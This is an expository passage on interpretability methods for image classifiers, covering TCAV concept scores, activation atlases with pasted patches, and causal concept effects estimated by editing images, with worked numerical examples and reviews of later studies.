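The third story concerns fire engine, police van, school bus, jeep, cab, ambulance and beach wagon (an estate car). Many links connect these classes. The highest-ranked cluster contains windows, for example from beach wagons and police vans, and another contains the sides of cars, from jeeps and cabs. Other clusters contain wheels and urban backgrounds. The urban background is not influential for jeeps, and the user finds that the jeep photographs show deserts and woodland rather than cities.

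The fictional user concludes that windows and car sides are the most salient features GoogLeNet uses to classify something as a car, ahead of wheels and headlights. The scores cannot support this ranking because they measure how often a concept raises the logit, not by how much. If windows scored 0.95 and wheels 0.85, windows would raise the logit in more photographs, but wheels might raise it by more in each.

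Features that all seven classes share also do little to help the network tell them apart. If windows raise every vehicle logit equally, they do not affect the network's choice between "ambulance" and "police van". Windows could still help the network distinguish vehicles from animals.

Matched removals are the necessary follow-up. An analyst could replace the windows with painted metal in photographs of all seven classes, do the same with the wheels and with plain body panels of equal area, and compare the changes in all seven logits. To test the urban background, the analyst would move the same jeep from the desert to a street. Vehicles and streets occur together so often that the concept vector for one may partly represent the other, a problem that needs its own methods. Concepts can also predict a class because of how people take photographs. Ghorbani and colleagues found that players'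 jerseys were the most important concept for "basketball", and 48 of the 50 training images they inspected contained a jersey.

### Ten people use the tool

Huang and colleagues tested ConceptExplainer with nine graduate students in computer science and one data analyst, none of whom had expertise in deep learning. The participants examined single classes, pairs of similar classes and the seven vehicles, and then explored freely. Sessions lasted 86 minutes on average. Most participants rated the tool as easy to understand, use and learn, and they found it easy to spot links such as white fur in Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies. Some of the automatically generated concepts made no sense to them, and trying to interpret these slowed them down. The researchers reported ratings and comments but did not measure whether participants' conclusions about GoogLeNet were correct, which would have required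 a ground truth.

Participants also asked questions that the tool could not answer:

- Why did GoogLeNet misclassify some images although their concepts had a strong positive influence?
- Why did it classify cabs correctly when all the concepts had a negative influence?
- Why did the letters of the word "police" count against "police van"?

The definition of sensitivity partly answers the cab question. A negative value means that slightly more of a concept would lower the cab logit, but that logit can still be the highest. Similarly, a concept can raise the logit of the correct class while another class's logit remains higher. ConceptExplainer makes it easy to mistake sensitivity for an explanation of the label. When GoogLeNet labelled a police van "ambulance", for example, Huang and colleagues attributed the error to the slightly higher influence scores of the ambulance concepts. But these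 scores measure how the logits would respond to a small change, and they do not add up to the logits that produced the label.

The question about the letters is harder, since Ghorbani and colleagues found the opposite for Inception-V3, where the "police" letters were important for "police van" and the asphalt was not. The two studies used different networks, layers and photographs, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. The cluster in ConceptExplainer may also have contained something besides letters, such as white panels that are more typical of ambulances. An analyst could paint over the letters in several photographs and, as a control, replace them with a meaningless word in the same style. If the letters lower the "police van" logit, removing them should raise it.

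### How reliable concept vectors are

Research since 2022 has found several ways a TCAV score can mislead, even about the sign of an effect. One is the choice of layer. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) computed scores for "striped" at several layers of ResNet-50. Stripes appeared to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer, but no influence at earlier layers. In another network, trained on artificial images, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at another. Across 6 ImageNet classes and 16 concepts, the layers were evenly split on the direction of influence in only 2.1% of cases, although they differed considerably in 14%. ConceptExplainer computes scores at one layer at a time, so a user would not notice a contradiction without running it again at another layer.

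Concept vectors can also mix concepts that occur together. Nicolson and colleagues made a dataset of coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red. They trained a network to detect striped triangles of any colour, and it made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images with striped triangles. "Red" still received a high TCAV score for this class. The researchers conclude that the network probably did not use red, and that the vector for "red" partly represented "triangle". Red could have affected the logit without causing errors, but in a comparison dataset without the association between red and triangles, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers.

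Testing whether the classifier behind a concept vector recognises the concept in new images is a weak check of the vector, as Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke show in *Probing the Probes* (2025). They trained an ordinary classifier on ResNet-50's activations to detect a concept such as "horse". They then collected images without horses that it had mistaken for horses, and trained a second classifier to separate these from other images without horses. Over 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way, without any images of the concept, still detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing. The cosine similarity between the two classifiers' vectors averaged 0.62, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. An ordinary "horse" vector may therefore largely represent things that often appear with horses, such as fields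 and fences.

ConceptExplainer may have less of this problem, because its patches show less of the surroundings than whole photographs do. But its users have to name each concept themselves, initially from only five patches, so a name like "stripes" is a guess about what the network detects in all of them.

The random comparison images add noise. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same concept may score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved, under mild assumptions, that the variance of a concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, but the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling. For some images S(x) is close to zero, so a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of S(x) and change the count. They recommend averaging the scores from several runs, as ConceptExplainer does.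 Averaging 20 independent scores cuts the variance from the random images to a twentieth, but it doesn't address the choice of layer, the 50 photographs or the way the program cut them up.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, prefer to change the score itself. They use all the examples to compute a single vector and estimate τ(x), the standard deviation of S(x) that results from the choice of examples. The new score is

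α-TCAV score = average over the images of Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. If S(x) is 0.02 and τ(x) is 0.2, the image contributes Φ(0.1) = 0.54 to the average, whereas it would contribute 1 in the original score. Schnoor and colleagues argue that the new score makes it unnecessary to split the examples over many runs. Wenkmann and Garreau's advice applies to the original score, so the two positions do not conflict. If the noise is roughly normal and S(x) is suitably scaled, the new score has the same average as the multi-run score and no more variance.

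The new score measures how confident the analyst can be that the influence is positive, but still not how large the influence is. With enough data, even a negligible influence will score close to 1. For instance, with 100 times as many examples, τ(x) would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and the same sensitivity of 0.02 would contribute Φ(1) = 0.84.

People can also change a score deliberately by altering the example images. A 2025 case study in *GCAV*, which presents a method for making concept vectors consistent across layers, altered the images for "dotted" so that their activations in GoogLeNet resembled those for "striped". The TCAV score of "dotted" for zebras rose from 0.52 to 0.96, although the network and the zebra photographs stayed the same.

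TCAV remains in use despite these problems. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) applies it to networks that predict where species live. It uses 500 runs per score and a steadier method of computing concept vectors, subtracting the average activation of the random images from that of the concept images. This should reduce noise, but *ICON decomposition* (2026) lists the influence of correlated concepts as a basic weakness of concept vectors.

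A concept link between two classes is evidence that the network represents certain patches from both classes similarly, at the chosen layer and number of clusters. To show that either class's prediction depends on what those patches have in common, researchers would have to edit the images or the network.

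## Comparing two classes, then inserting a patch: activation atlases

Three years before ConceptExplainer, Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and colleagues at Google and OpenAI compared pairs of classes in the same network, GoogLeNet (which they call InceptionV1), and then edited photographs to test what they had found. Their paper, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), uses maps of small synthetic pictures, or icons, each representing a group of similar activations in one layer. One such map led the researchers to suspect that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale would change the label to "great white shark", and it did.

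### How the atlas is built

GoogLeNet applies the same filters at every position in an image, so each layer produces a separate list of activations, perhaps 512 numbers long, for each position. The steps are:

1. Run a million random ImageNet training photographs through the network. For each one, record the activations at one random position in the chosen layer.
2. Arrange the million lists on a flat map with UMAP, a program that places similar lists close together.
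3. Draw a grid over the map and average the activations in each cell.
4. Generate an icon for each cell that produces activations similar to the average.
5. Label each cell with the class it supports most.

Step 4 is a form of feature visualization. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a score:

score = (h · v) × [(h · v) / (|h| |v|)]^n

Here v is the cell's average and h is the list of activations that the icon produces. The first factor, the dot product, is large when the icon strongly activates the same neurons as v. The second, the cosine similarity, depends only on the proportions between the activations, and a higher n gives it more weight. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019), which reuses the method, sets n to 4. At that setting, an icon with a dot product of 10 and a cosine of 0.5 scores 0.6, while one with a dot product of 6 and a cosine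 of 0.9 scores 3.9. Carter and Armstrong's team found that the extra weight on cosine similarity helped but did not fully understand why.

For step 5, the researchers estimate how much each list of activations contributed to the logit of each class:

attribution to class c = h · (gradient of the class c logit with respect to h)

They multiply each activation by the rate at which the logit rises with it, and add up the results. Unlike a TCAV score, this sum reflects the size of the effect. In mixed5b, the last layer before the logits, this is straightforward because the logits are weighted sums of the activations. In earlier layers it is an approximation, because the effect of an activation depends on what else is in the image.

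The atlas then averages the attributions in each cell, which hides that dependence. Suppose windows add 3 to the fireboat logit when they have water around them and subtract 1 otherwise. If half of the windows in a cell come from each setting, the cell's attribution is +1, which is wrong for both settings.

The map also depends on the UMAP settings and grid size, and if a cell is too large, averaging can hide an important feature. The researchers tried standard clustering methods instead, but found the resulting icons harder to interpret.

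### Fireboats and streetcars

In mixed4c, the layer that ConceptExplainer uses by default, one region of the atlas contains icons of water. These icons support "seashore", but also "starfish", "sea lion" and "hippopotamus", although no animal is visible in them. Many features in the middle of the network serve several classes, and later layers combine these features. For example, sand and water have separate icons in mixed4c that both support "sandbar", but they appear together in a single icon in the later layer mixed5b.

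The atlas of mixed4d, a layer between these two, highlights windows, cranes and water for "fireboat". The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". When the researchers highlighted both classes' activations on the same map, windows appeared for both, water favoured "fireboat" and buildings favoured "streetcar".

The network therefore cannot identify a fireboat from the windows alone, but it may be able to from windows and water together. This is a plausible account of how the network separates the classes, but the researchers did not test it, for example by replacing the water around a fireboat with a street. They also say they cherry-picked the regions they compared.

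### From a map to a pasted patch

To compare two similar classes, the researchers kept only the activations with a large attribution to at least one of them. They arranged these activations horizontally by the difference between their attributions to the two classes, and vertically by their similarity to one another. Icons near the left or right edge show the features that should best separate the classes.

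For "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the snorkel side contained clear tubes and the scuba side contained something round, shiny and metallic. The metallic activations also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The researchers suspected that the network was using a locomotive feature to detect divers' air tanks, so they pasted a picture resembling the icon into a photograph of a snorkeller. They did the same for two other pairs of classes.

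| Photograph | Target class | Feature on the target's side | Class the feature also supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| snorkel | scuba diver | round, shiny metal | steam locomotive |
| grey whale | great white shark | red and white pattern | baseball |
| frying pan | wok | noodles | carbonara |

They call the metallic feature "multi-use" because it responds to different things that look alike. The red and white pattern is another example, since it seems to respond to both a baseball's stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Shan Carter (2019), in a Google post also called *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, describes this as a possible shortcut. Sharing a window feature between fireboats and streetcars is harmless because both have windows, but a network that confuses stitching with teeth can make strange mistakes.

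A small baseball changed the label from "grey whale" to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". The shark label may have come first because the sea in the photograph had already raised its logit. Suppose the logits start at 10 for whale, 8 for shark and 2 for baseball, and each unit of ball size adds 3 to shark and 6 to baseball. At size 1, shark has the highest logit, with 11 against 10 for whale and 8 for baseball. At size 3, baseball has the highest, with 20 against 17 for shark.

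The noodles lowered the score for "frying pan" less than the other patches lowered the scores for the original classes. Their icons were closer to the middle of the map, which means noodles supported "wok" only slightly more than "frying pan". If the frying pan logit is 10 and the wok logit is 8, a patch that adds 3 to "wok" changes the label, unless it also adds 2 to "frying pan". The researchers suspect that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans.

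The noodle error would then be different in kind from the baseball error, because the network may detect noodles correctly but treat them as evidence about the pan. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* describes noodles as correlated with the right answer but not a cause of it, and compares this to the errors behind unfair or biased decisions.

### Dozens of patches and a noise control

Three edited photographs could have worked by chance, so the researchers ran a larger test. For each pair of classes, they pasted ten patches, including the one from the example, into 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The label changed to the target class in about 2 in 5 photographs. When they used the most effective corner and patch size for each photograph, the rate rose to about half.

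Success rates varied widely between patches. OpenAI reports a rate of 45% for the noodles, which is close to the overall average, and up to 93% for patches that exploited multi-use features.

A patch can also change the label by covering evidence for the original class, such as the whale's head. To control for this, the researchers compared each patch with a patch of random noise. If the baseball produces "great white shark" much more often than noise of the same size in the same place, covering the whale is not enough to explain the change. For the higher success rate, a fair comparison must allow the noise the same choice of corners and sizes.

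Noise lacks the smooth outline and recognisable parts of a real object, so it does not control for them. An orange of the same size would be a stricter control for the baseball. Pasting in a plain white ball, and then the same ball with red stitching, would test whether the stitching is what matters.

The results apply to one network and might differ on new photographs, because those tested came from the network's training set. The researchers also warn that many class comparisons reveal no useful patch and that some icons lead to patches with no effect. Their patches show that the method can find weaknesses, but not how often a difference on the map predicts the effect of an edit.

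### Why insertion does not explain ordinary photographs

The patch test shows that a metallic object can push a photograph of a snorkeller towards "scuba diver". It does not show that the network recognises ordinary photographs of scuba divers by means of the locomotive feature. Two simple rules illustrate the gap, where m is 1 if the metallic feature is present and g is 1 if the diver's other equipment is:

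- **Rule A:** scuba logit = 4 · max(m, g)
- **Rule B:** scuba logit = 4 · m + 4 · g

Pasting metal into a photograph with neither feature raises the logit from 0 to 4 under both rules. In an ordinary scuba photograph, which has both features, removing the air tank leaves the logit at 4 under rule A but lowers it from 8 to 4 under rule B. Only removal distinguishes a feature that could support the class from one the prediction currently depends on.

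A suitable removal test would be to paint out the air tanks in many scuba photographs, fill the gaps with water or wetsuit, and compare the fall in the scuba logit with the effect of equally large edits elsewhere. Shan Carter and colleagues do not report such a test. Even if the logit did not fall, duplicated evidence could be hiding the feature's contribution, as under rule A.

A simpler check, which requires no editing, is to see how many of the metallic activations came from scuba photographs. The atlas selects activations by their effect on the scuba logit, not by the label of the source photograph, so the metallic ones could have come largely from photographs of locomotives. If few came from scuba photographs, the feature could hardly explain how the network usually recognises divers, and a patch that exploits it would resemble a sufficient pixel set made of background.

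### Replication on a second network

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) repeated the patch tests on ResNet-18 with patches chosen by a program. The program first generates artificial patches that push images of one class towards another. It then searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce similar activations near the end of the network. It discards candidates that the network already associates with the target class, tries the 300 most similar on 50 photographs, and keeps the best ten.

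The researchers applied the program to all nine successful ImageNet patch tests they knew of, three of which came from the atlas work. It found working patches for all nine, most with features that resembled the original ones. This makes it less likely that the weaknesses are specific to GoogLeNet. However, both networks learned from ImageNet, so they could have picked up the same coincidences.

A wider search tested ten patches for each of 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. Only 6.9% of the patches changed the label to the target class in at least half of the photographs. The researchers also cut patches from the middle of photographs of the target class and selected the best in the same way, and 10.4% of those succeeded. Patches almost never worked between unrelated classes. When the researchers tried to change the label from clothing to vehicles and other traffic objects, only one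 of 1,000 patches worked in at least half of the photographs. The baseball probably works partly because whales and sharks are already easily confused.

People still have to interpret the patches that the automatic search finds. To make the classifier label a redbone as a vizsla (both are reddish-brown dogs), the search selected images that shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. The researchers could not tell which of these mattered. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) had used artificial patches similarly. They used the patches to predict false associations, then tested those predictions by pasting in natural images.

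### How far the icons can be trusted

Every hypothesis from an atlas depends on someone interpreting an icon, and later work has questioned how well feature visualization supports this. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a different square covered, and asked which would activate a given part of GoogLeNet more strongly. People given no further information were right 60% of the time, and those who saw feature visualizations were right about 67% of the time. But people who instead saw natural photographs that strongly activated the same part did equally well, so an analyst has good reason to inspect the photographs behind each icon.

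In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether GoogLeNet processes visualizations the same way as photographs. For each class, they generated an image to maximise the class logit and compared its activations with those of photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualization of a class was about as similar to photographs of that class as photographs of other classes were. The similarity increased only in later layers.

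They also built a network whose visualizations could show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An added circuit detected whether the input was a photograph or a visualization and changed the response accordingly. The researchers also proved that the inputs producing a neuron's highest and lowest activations do not, in general, determine how it responds to other inputs. The two formulas for the toy zebra logit, for example, have the same extremes but differ in between. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis.

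This criticism applies only partly to the atlas. Its icons are fitted to averages of activations from real photographs, while Geirhos and colleagues tested images that maximise a class logit. The attributions also come from real photographs, and the researchers tested their patches on real photographs. A misleading icon could lead an analyst to choose the wrong patch or misname a feature, but it would not invalidate a measured change from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

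A test with planted faults gives a better idea of how often such images help people. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained ResNet-50 to make 12 specific mistakes, such as labelling pictures that contained a fork "cicada". They showed people synthetic images from nine methods and asked them to pick the cause of each mistake from eight options. On average, no method led people to the right answer more than half of the time, and a standard form of feature visualization was among the worst. Visualizing single neurons inside the network was less effective than visualizing the output for the wrong class. The researchers suggest this is because networks usually represent a feature in several neurons together. Atlases, which they did not test, are built from whole lists of activations for the same reason.

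Newer methods try to make the pictures more natural. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) match the distribution of activations in real photographs instead of maximising a neuron's activation. They also give less weight to activations that are irrelevant to the neuron, such as those for the grass behind a bird when the neuron detects beaks. In their user study, people found the results easier to understand. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that the hand-designed constraints in earlier methods can introduce their own biases. Clearer pictures are easier to turn into patches, but researchers still have to test the patches.

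In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) built atlases for a vision transformer that classifies microscope images of tissue. Four pathologists labelled the icons, and the researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.58 for nine types of tissue. For cancers, it ranged from 0.82 in the easiest task to 0.11 in the hardest, which had 11 subclasses. The pathologists also agreed less about real images when the classes were more alike, so the icons were not the only source of disagreement. Gustav and colleagues describe atlases as exploratory summaries, not causal explanations.

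If inserting a patch pushes a network from one class towards another more often than inserting matched control patches does, this supports the claim that the patch's content can cause the shift. Only removing the same feature from ordinary photographs of the target class can show that the network depends on it to label those photographs.

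## Separating concepts that occur together

Pasting a baseball into a photograph of a whale changes only the pixels under the ball. Snow, fur colour and age are harder to isolate because they spread over much of an image and usually appear with other concepts. An analyst who only compares photographs may therefore attribute the effect of one concept to another that appears with it.

### Snow and white fur

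Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "wolf" if and only if it shows white fur. White fur appears in 80% of snowy photographs and 20% of others. Given 1,000 photographs of each kind, the classifier labels 800 of the snowy ones and 200 of the others "wolf".

| Photographs | "Wolf" answers with snow | "Wolf" answers without snow | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White fur | 800 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 0 |
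| No white fur | 0 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 0 |
| All | 800 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 0.6 |

Adding snow to a photograph, or removing it, never changes the classifier's answer as long as the fur stays the same, so the effect of snow alone is 0. Snow seems to matter a great deal in the bottom row because of a confounder, white fur. We can see this without editing any photographs by comparing those with the same fur in the first two rows, but only because we knew to sort them by fur. Goyal and colleagues argue that analysts cannot hope to account for every confounder in real photographs.

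Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, found a similar pattern in two ResNet-50 networks that classified faces as male or female. On portraits of members of parliament, both networks did significantly worse on dark-skinned women than on other groups. However, almost none of the light-skinned women in the portraits had short hair, so the effects of skin tone and hair length were hard to separate. The researchers then generated matched sets of eight faces that combined light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. On these faces, skin tone had a negligible effect on errors, while hair length, age, facial hair and makeup all had significant effects. These results suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin tone to the training data, whereas the portrait results alone suggest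 adding more dark-skinned women.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect (CaCE) of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the output for image I, and E is the average over images. do(C = 1) means the experimenter puts the concept into every image, instead of selecting the images that already have it. In the wolf example, half of the photographs show white fur whatever the experimenter does to the snow, so the effect is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Without the two "do" terms, the formula gives the observed difference, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

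The causal graph runs from concepts to image to output, with a dashed line joining concepts that tend to occur together. The analyst can compute the output from an image, but has no formula for how concepts produce the image. A concept's effect on the output also depends on how the concept gets into the image. Pasting the same cut-out car into every photograph is much simpler than the process that puts cars on real streets, and a classifier may respond differently to the two.

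The definition assumes that an experimenter can change one concept without changing the others, which may be impossible if two concepts exclude each other. It also takes an average, which can hide effects that cancel out.

Goyal and colleagues train a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) on the classifier's training images to stand in for the unknown step. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns such a list, together with a class label and a concept label, back into an image. They estimate the effect in two ways. For the decoder-only estimate, they decode a random list once with the concept and once without, and compare the classifier's outputs for the two images. For the encoder-decoder estimate, they encode a real image, decode it with the concept label switched, and compare the classifier's outputs for the new image and the original.

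### Comparing the scores with the true effect

To test these estimates, the researchers built datasets in which they could make the correct edit themselves. One contained horizontal and vertical bars in red or green, and the network had to name the orientation. In another, they pasted the same kind of object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, and a ResNet-50 had to name the room. They chose these rooms because they look alike, since the network learned to ignore the object when the scenes were easy to tell apart.

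The table's second column gives the share of each class that had the concept (red bars, or the pasted object). The observed difference is the average output with the concept minus the average output without it.

| Dataset | Concept in each class | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder | Observed difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
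| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Rooms | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Rooms | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The observed difference for the bars mostly reflects the dataset. If the classes are equally large, a perfect classifier that ignores colour will predict "horizontal" for 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars in the first row, a difference of 0.2. The measured difference was 0.21. In the 99% / 1% row, the same classifier would produce a difference of 0.98. The real network did use colour, and its difference was 1.00, so the score barely distinguishes it from a classifier that ignores colour.

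TCAV scores don't measure the size of an effect, so they need not match the true values, but they can also rank networks in the wrong order. In another test, 90% of the bars in one class and 10% in the other were red, and the network had enough training data to learn not to use colour. The true effect of colour was 0, but the TCAV score was 1.0, higher than the 0.96 for the 98% / 2% network, whose output did depend on colour.

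The decoder-only estimate stayed within 0.07 of the true effect in every row. The encoder-decoder estimate was often about half the true effect or less. This may be because the encoded list still contains the colour, so switching the concept label only partly changes the image.

Both estimates were again close to the true effect on handwritten digits, where each digit had a typical colour. The true effect fell from 0.094 to 0.058 as the researchers weakened the link between digit and colour, and the decoder-only estimate stayed within 0.003 of it. The observed difference was about 0.06 too high throughout. For blonde hair in celebrity photographs there was no true value, so the researchers used another image generator, StarGAN, as the reference. Agreement between two generators is weaker evidence, since both may have learned the same associations.

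For cases without a known answer, Goyal and colleagues propose checking that changing something that must matter has a large effect and that changing something irrelevant has none, as should be the case. On the digits, changing the digit had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2, and adding a random mark had an effect of 0.003. The random mark is an easy test because it occurs independently of everything else, so the generator has no false association to learn. A better test of confounding would use a mark that usually appears with one digit but that the classifier is known to ignore.

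*Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2020) estimates the part of each concept that is free of confounding, without generating images. It uses that part in place of the original concept, including in TCAV.

### Editing one property by degrees

The causal concept effect is an average, and what holds for a class may not hold for a particular photograph, where another property may hide or outweigh the one under test. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, a paper for the WACV 2026 computer-vision conference, therefore change one property of one image in small steps:

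1. Give an image editor a photograph and an instruction, such as "change the fur color to black".
2. Generate a series of versions that follow the instruction more and more strongly.
3. Run the classifier on each version and record the output.
4. Estimate the slope of the output at each version from its neighbours, and average the sizes of the slopes.

The editor is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it gradually. At each stage it predicts the noise with and without the instruction and combines the two:

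prediction = without + s · (with − without)

A larger s makes the editor follow the instruction more strongly. For one photograph of a dog, s ran from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, which makes 92 versions. The final score is

score = (|slope 1| + |slope 2| + … + |slope n|) / n

A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step. With only two versions, the score is the absolute difference between their outputs, which is the size of the causal concept effect for that image. A longer series can reveal effects that appear only in the middle. Suppose an age classifier is given a series of images in which a young person's hair changes from brown to grey to platinum blonde. It may predict "old" for grey hair and "young" for the other two colors, so comparing only the first and last images would miss the effect.

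Random fluctuations also produce slopes, so Penzel and Denzler shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and compare the original score with the shuffled ones. If the outputs are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, neighbours differ by 0.2. In the shuffled order 0.5, 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, they differ by 0.55 on average. Shuffling tends to increase these differences when the response is smooth, but has no consistent effect on noise. The test can detect a very small response if it is smooth enough, so a significant result does not mean that the property has a large effect on the output.

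### Cats and dogs with opposite colour biases

To create a test with a known answer, Penzel and Denzler trained three copies of ConvMixer, a convolutional network, to distinguish cats from dogs. They trained the first on animals of all colours, the second on only dark cats and light dogs, and the third on only light cats and dark dogs. Another AI model had sorted the photographs by fur colour, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

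The networks' accuracy confirms the biases. The unbiased network was right about 90% of the time on every test set. The network trained on dark cats was 94% accurate on new photographs of dark cats and light dogs, but only 46% accurate when the colours were reversed. The other biased network's accuracy fell from 93% to 48%. A network that used only colour would have been wrong almost every time after the reversal, so both biased networks must also have learned something else about the animals. The known bias is therefore the correct explanation of each network's overall behaviour, but not of its decision on every photograph.

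When the researchers darkened the fur of a light dog, both biased networks changed their predictions to match the colour. The unbiased network kept predicting "dog", but its output also moved towards "cat", and its score of 0.0099 was close to the biased networks' 0.0109 and 0.0110. For this dog, the curves and the changes in predicted label distinguish the biased networks from the unbiased one much better than the score does.

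The averages over many photographs are clearer.

| Edit | Unbiased | Trained on dark cats, light dogs | Trained on light cats, dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark cats made lighter | 0.0015 | 0.0047 | 0.0031 |
| Light cats made darker | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0041 |
| Light dogs made darker | 0.0009 | 0.0034 | 0.0030 |
| Dark dogs made lighter | 0.0011 | 0.0030 | 0.0039 |

The biased networks responded two to four times as strongly as the unbiased one. All three received the same edited images, so faults in the editing cannot easily explain the gap. Comparing the effects of different properties is less reliable, because one step of background brightness is not equivalent to one step of fur colour. Darkening the background of the same dog gave scores of at most 0.0006. These effects were also all statistically significant, including one of 0.00006.

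Penzel and Denzler also tested how well the score predicts whether an edit will change a label. For the two biased networks, it was right 84% and 82% of the time. They also tried predicting this from how much a heat map changed after the edit, and the best of six kinds of heat map reached 68%. But the score is calculated from the same outputs that determine whether the label changes, which gives it a large advantage.

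### Coloured patches and rotating toys

Some edits don't need an image generator. In a set of skin photographs, coloured patches appear with harmless moles, so a network may learn to treat them as a sign of health. Penzel and Denzler trained four types of network with and without this bias, then faded patches into photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer. The scores were 0.0021 to 0.0053 for the biased networks and at most 0.0006 for the unbiased ones. On average, the patches made the biased ResNet18 label the melanomas harmless. The patches could also affect the scores by covering skin, and the unbiased networks act as a control for this.

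The researchers then tested CLIP, a network that matches images with text, on photographs of a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus turning on a turntable. They used cosine similarity to compare each photograph with ten descriptions of each animal, such as "standing elephant". The similarity rose and fell as the toys turned, and every effect was significant, but CLIP always matched each toy to the right animal. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* reports the highest similarity when the toy is sideways, but according to its supplement, this holds only for the stegosaurus. The elephant and giraffe peaked shortly after half a turn, when the giraffe's head was in profile.

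A toy rotated on a turntable keeps the same species and colour, but the visible parts and the way light falls on them change. CLIP may therefore be responding to a visible head, for example, rather than to orientation itself. The researchers also rotated a computer model of a frog about three axes, and the similarity fell most when the frog was upside down.

### When the editor changes something else

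Goyal and colleagues warn that an image generator can bring back the confounding that an edit was supposed to remove. In the wolf example, suppose an editor produces white fur in 80% of the pictures where it adds snow and in 20% of those where it removes snow. The estimated effect of snow would be 0.6, the same misleading difference as in the original photographs.

Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that images and their labels alone do not determine the correct edit. Even knowing how the concepts cause one another may not be enough. In their example, a dataset contains mostly older men and younger women, and an editor that makes a woman older may also make her look male. Their method preserves only the features that the user chooses, so others can still change. Pan and Bareinboim also want an older face to have greyer hair, because age causes grey hair. That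 makes the picture more realistic, but an analyst who wants to know whether a classifier uses wrinkles needs the hair to stay the same.

A generator can also fail in the opposite way, by not making the intended edit. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women's faces, a rare combination in their training data. Their generator left the faces largely unchanged and achieved the intended classification only 1.3% of the time, compared with 75% for an older method that pasted on unconvincing beards. An analyst who looked only at the predictions could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores beards.

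Penzel and Denzler's main safeguard is to look at the edited images. The fur edits usually worked, but the background edits did not. One changed the foreground more than the background, and another turned the animal into a different one. They replaced the background edits with a simple program that brightened or darkened pixels towards the edge of the picture. Even this sometimes affected the animal, and at strong settings the unbiased network mistook some dogs for cats. They conclude that people still need to inspect the edits. For ten dogs and ten cats whose fur edits they checked, the scores were higher than the averages over all the photographs, which suggests that some of the unchecked edits failed.

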